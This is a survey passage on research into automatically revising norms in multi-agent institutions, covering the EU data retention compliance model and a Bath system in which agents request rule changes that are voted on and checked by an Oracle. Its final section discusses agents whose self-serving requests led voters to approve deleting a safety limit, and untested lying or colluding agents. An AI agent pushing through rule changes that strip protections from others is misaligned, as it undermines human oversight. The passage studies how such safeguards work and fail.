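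Secondary legislation, which ministers or other bodies make under powers from a parliament, is also subordinate to a recognised superior law. Li, Balke, De Vos, Padget and Satoh addressed its revision in *A Model-Based Approach to the Automatic Revision of Secondary Legislation* (2013). According to Li, the method proposes revisions that make the secondary legislation consistent with the superior law, which could in principle help legislators and legal departments. Later work at Bath returned to the problem of revising rules that are subject to higher ones.

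The contract between the British and Italian companies has no such order, since neither country's law ranks above the other's. Li and colleagues also point out that the companies cannot change either law, so repair does not apply to this case. The companies can change only the contract.

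## Revising norms under higher rules and at agents' request, 2015–2026

In other areas of law, the ranking is clear. A member state's legislation must comply with EU directives, and the directives must comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But these texts use different vocabularies. For example, the charter requires fair processing of personal data, whereas a statute lists the records phone companies must keep. Li's program compares institutions that use the same names for the same things, so it could not compare these texts. Thomas King, then a doctoral student at Delft University of Technology, worked on this problem with Li, De Vos, Padget and others.

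### Norms about norms

King, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions*, arrange institutions in tiers. Norms in the lowest tier apply to agents, and norms in each higher tier apply to the norms of the tier below. In their example, someone offers a photographer a contract for photographs of weather damage. The photographer has a policy that prohibits any such contract from obliging them to reveal a location while in a sensitive area.

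A higher institution judges the lower one but cannot change its state, whereas the institutions in a multi-institution can change each other's states. Designers can therefore break the rules that apply to them, as agents could in the earlier models, for instance if a forbidden norm benefits them more than the penalty harms them.

This work also reverses InstAL's default, so that everything is permitted unless a norm prohibits it, as in most legislation. King and colleagues write an obligation as obl(*a*, *d*), without naming a violation. Since *a* can itself be a norm, obligations can be nested. For example, obl(obl(*a*, now), now) requires the institution below to impose an immediate obligation to do *a*.

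### The data retention case

In 2006 the EU issued a directive that required member states to make communications companies keep metadata, such as the time and place of a phone call, for between 6 and 24 months. The UK implemented it in 2009. In 2014 the European Court of Justice annulled the directive because it breached the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking*, King, De Vos and colleagues (2017) modelled the UK regulations, the directive and the charter as three institutions, with the directive governing the regulations and the charter governing the directive.

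The software copies the norms that a lower institution imposes into the state of the institution above, where counts-as rules give them a more abstract meaning. When a user named Ada uses a phone or internet service, the charter's model interprets the directive as follows:

1. The directive obliges the UK to oblige the company to store Ada's metadata.
2. Storing metadata counts as storing personal data, so the directive also demands an obligation to store personal data.
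3. Ada has not consented, so storing the data counts as non-consensual processing. The directive therefore demands an obligation to process data without consent.
4. Obliging someone to process data without consent counts as unfair data processing.
5. The charter prohibits unfair data processing, so a violation occurs.

In general, if *a* counts as *b* in the current context, obl(*a*, *d*) counts as obl(*b*, *d*). The condition for prohibitions is stricter, because only a ban on every listed way of doing *b* counts as a ban on *b*. For example, storing metadata and storing the content of messages both count as storing personal data, so a ban on storing metadata alone does not count as a ban on storing personal data. This works only if the modellers have listed every way of doing *b*.

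King and colleagues ran the three institutions on a sequence of 17 events. The UK regulations complied with the directive. They prohibited deleting data before 12 months and required it by 13 months, which counted in the directive's model as keeping data for between 6 and 24 months. The directive violated four of the charter's prohibitions, on unfair processing, disrespect for privacy, unprotected data and a lack of control by an independent authority. After Ada consented and used the service again, the directive violated only the last three, because the data was no longer processed without consent.

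One violation is enough to show that the directive can breach the charter. The result for the UK regulations is weaker, because it covers only this sequence of events. King and colleagues also say that a later ban on storage outside the EU prevents a further violation. But Ada does not use the service again after the ban, so the directive imposes no new duty to store data and the ban is not tested.

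King and colleagues took the crucial counts-as rules from the judgment, so the program did not reach the court's conclusion independently. The case shows that the framework can represent the court's interpretation and apply it mechanically. The model also simplifies the court's reasoning, because any obligation to store personal data counts as disrespect for privacy, and even a narrow, carefully supervised retention law would fail. The court found that this particular duty to retain data interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary, and did not hold that every such duty is unlawful.

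King and colleagues also raise a philosophical objection themselves. Even if Lancelot never existed, someone can believe that King Arthur killed Lancelot without believing that he killed a person who never existed. Obligations may work the same way, in which case a duty to store metadata might not be a duty to store personal data, even if metadata counts as personal data. They assume that whoever puts a counts-as rule into an institution also means it to apply to obligations. This is reasonable for a court whose interpretation binds the legislature, but less so if the two institutions have equal authority.

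As with the original InstAL, they prove that the translation into a logic program is sound and complete. However, nesting can make the program much larger. An obligation to do *a* before *d* is equivalent to a prohibition on *d* before *a*, so each norm can be written in two ways, and the number of equivalent forms multiplies with each level of nesting. Their bound on the size of the program contains the factor 2^(*m*+*n*), where *m* and *n* are the nesting levels of the norm's aim and deadline.

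### Repairing a non-compliant institution

King, Li and colleagues (2016) present an automatic way to repair a non-compliant institution, whose designer would otherwise have to accept the punishment or search for the fault by hand. *Revising Institutions Governed by Institutions for Compliant Regulations*, first presented at the 2015 COIN workshop, uses each compliance failure as a negative example for inductive logic programming, as Li's method did with conflicts. King's resulting doctoral thesis, *Governing Governance* (2016), describes the repairs as minimal additions, deletions and modifications of counts-as rules.

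Li's procedure kept the number of edits to the rules small. King and colleagues instead minimise the change in the regulations' outcomes, to stay close to the designers' intentions. This seems a better measure, since a single edit, like the one to Lord's rules for war, can alter many outcomes.

A repaired rule still has to be enacted. King, Dignum and Jonker address this step in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, which Padget did not co-write. They treat the procedure for changing rules as a further set of counts-as rules, under which a majority vote can count as a rule change. In all of this work, however, the agents governed by the rules have no part in revising them.

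### Bringing agents into the process

Andreasa Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, all at Bath, wanted agents to have a part in revising norms. In a 2019 article, they argued that one cannot properly understand how a norm emerges without studying how it arises and spreads. Their 2020 paper, *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, describes two lines of research that had little contact with each other.

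Researchers who study norm emergence mostly simulate agents that make decisions in simple ways. In these simulations, a norm is an action that agents come to prefer through interaction, and researchers say it has emerged when a chosen percentage of agents follow it. Nobody writes the norm down, so groups of agents can follow different norms and disagree about which one prevails. Normative systems do have written norms, but usually a central mechanism with a view of the whole system creates them, and the participants have no say.

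Morris-Martin and colleagues propose to combine the two. Agents' experiences would prompt changes to explicit norms, and a norm would emerge once enough agents had adopted it. They cite two principles from Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources: people affected by rules should help make them, and rules should suit local needs. An agent might request a change because obeying the norms leads to a conflict, because repeatedly breaking them is the rational choice, or because it has found a better way to reach its goals.

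Most agents would lack the knowledge to write a sound norm, and requiring that knowledge would exclude simpler agents. The framework therefore assigns each agent to a synthesiser, a specialised agent that receives requests and drafts revisions. The stages after a norm is created are telling agents about it, letting them decide whether to adopt it, and observing whether it emerges.

### One request, step by step

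Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, built the creation stage. Padget is a coauthor, as is Oliver Ray of the University of Bristol, who developed the learning program XHAIL. Their test case is a building with separate rooms, loosely based on a scenario by Marek Sergot. One rule concerns overcrowding:

```
capacityExceededViol(L) when occupancy(L,X),
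    max(L,Y), bigger(X,Y);
```

The rule is violated while room L has more occupants (X) than the maximum (Y). Agents can still enter a full room. The designers want to allow more occupants during meetings, but the rule has no such exception.

Suppose that a room for one person is hosting a meeting, and a second agent enters. The revision then goes through six steps:

1. **Request.** The agent notices the violation, leaves the room and contacts its synthesiser. It reports what it tried to do, what happened, what it expected and why.
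2. **Examples.** The synthesiser retrieves up to seven states, namely the one in which the agent acted and up to three on either side. The software extracts facts that should or should not have been true. Here, the violation should not have been.
3. **Learning.** XHAIL looks for a revision that fits the examples. As De Vos (2025), in *Evolving Normative Systems*, explains, the software first rewrites each revisable rule so that XHAIL can switch off any of its conditions or add an exception.
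4. **Translation.** The software turns the result back into InstAL.
5. **Vote.** The other synthesisers check whether their own agents could successfully perform the same action under the new rules. The proposal needs a majority.
6. **Final decision.** An agent called the Oracle compares the proposal with a list of unacceptable revisions. If it is not on the list, the new institution replaces the old one while the system is running.

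The revised rule has one more condition:

```
capacityExceededViol(L) when occupancy(L,X),
    max(L,Y), bigger(X,Y), not meeting(L);
```

Overcrowding is still a violation at other times. Corapi's and Li's methods could also have learned such an exception, but they worked at design time and needed people to take part. Morris-Martin and colleagues automated the steps from request to replacement.

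### What the experiments tested

They ran four experiments, each with a different fault in the rules. Each run had eight ordinary agents, two synthesisers and two rooms.

| Fault | Repair | Successful runs out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room commits a violation | Delete the rule | 6 |
| No rule records that an agent has entered a room | Add the rule | 5 |
| The capacity limit has no exception for meetings | Add the exception | 8 |
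| The first-entry violation, plus an impossible condition in another rule | Delete the rule and the condition | 8 |

The five failures came from the synthesisers' partial view. Each synthesiser sees only the states in which its own agents act, so it may miss an action's effect if another synthesiser's agent acts next. In two runs XHAIL found no solution, and in three the researchers had to stop it by hand. They had first tried giving the learner a complete record, which mostly led to the same revisions but took much longer. They argue that in a running system the same problem will probably come up again, with better evidence.

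The researchers planted every fault and knew the right answer beforehand. They also marked by hand which rules XHAIL could revise, because the search would otherwise have been too large. For the fourth experiment, they adjusted what agents could observe so that both faults would appear in one request. The experiments show that the full cycle can work in a small system, but they provide little evidence about whether it could find an unexpected fault among hundreds of rules.

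In the 2020 proposal, synthesisers were supposed to discuss and amend each other's drafts. The 2023 program only has them vote, and with two synthesisers the majority consists of one voter. The stages of adoption and emergence remain proposals. The test agents always obey, so the tests did not examine whether agents would accept a new norm.

### Who controls the revision

Any participating agent may request a change. The test agents assume the rules are at fault whenever they encounter a violation, so they would complain about a sensible safety limit as readily as about a mistaken rule. The later steps therefore have to protect against self-serving requests.

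A synthesiser can reject a request that does not call for a change to the institution, and the learning step is meant to make the reported actions compliant without affecting anything else. Under the published procedure, the proposal then goes to a vote, and it reaches the Oracle only if the vote is favourable. In the capacity experiment, some proposals deleted the limit altogether, probably because the examples included no case in which overcrowding should still count as a violation. The Oracle rejected these proposals, so the other synthesiser must have approved them first. This is not surprising, since voters check whether their own agents could perform the action, which is easier without a limit, and do not check whether the limit protects anyone.

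The Oracle was therefore the effective safeguard, and it works only if someone has foreseen the harmful revision and put it on the list. Morris-Martin and colleagues mention experiments with other kinds of agent, but report only those with obedient agents that make honest requests. They report no test in which an agent lies or several agents collude.

They suggest that a more advanced learning agent or another institution could write the list, or that a higher-level institution of the kind King modelled could replace the Oracle. Revisions would then have to comply with general principles, which could cover cases that nobody had listed. The 2020 paper by Morris-Martin and colleagues also considers requiring human approval, especially for systems that deal directly with people or could cause a catastrophe. Human approval might prevent repeated revisions from destabilising the system. But they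 warn that people and the system may understand its goals differently, and someone would then have to settle the disagreement. The 2023 experiments included neither a higher-level institution nor human approval.

Davide Dell'Anna, Mehdi Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz start instead from the system's goals, in two papers that Morris-Martin and colleagues discuss. The 2018 paper uses a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to analyse how obeying or violating norms relates to achieving those goals. The method then selects a suitable set of three norms or assembles a new one. The 2019 paper revises the sanctions attached to norms.

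That approach is more likely to identify a norm that annoys individual agents but benefits the system, because it measures the benefit. But it could miss an agent whose goals the norms obstruct, as long as the system performs well. The Bath method responds to such an agent, but it bases each revision on at most seven states, which is very little evidence of how a norm affects other agents.

De Vos presented the joint work with Morris-Martin and Padget again in November 2025, in the talk that explains the learning step. The main example was still the violation for entering a room first. XHAIL found an exception with no conditions, which therefore always applied, and the software deleted the rule. The slides contain no new experiments. For future work, De Vos listed how agents internalise norms, the history of norms, their evolution, and self-governance.
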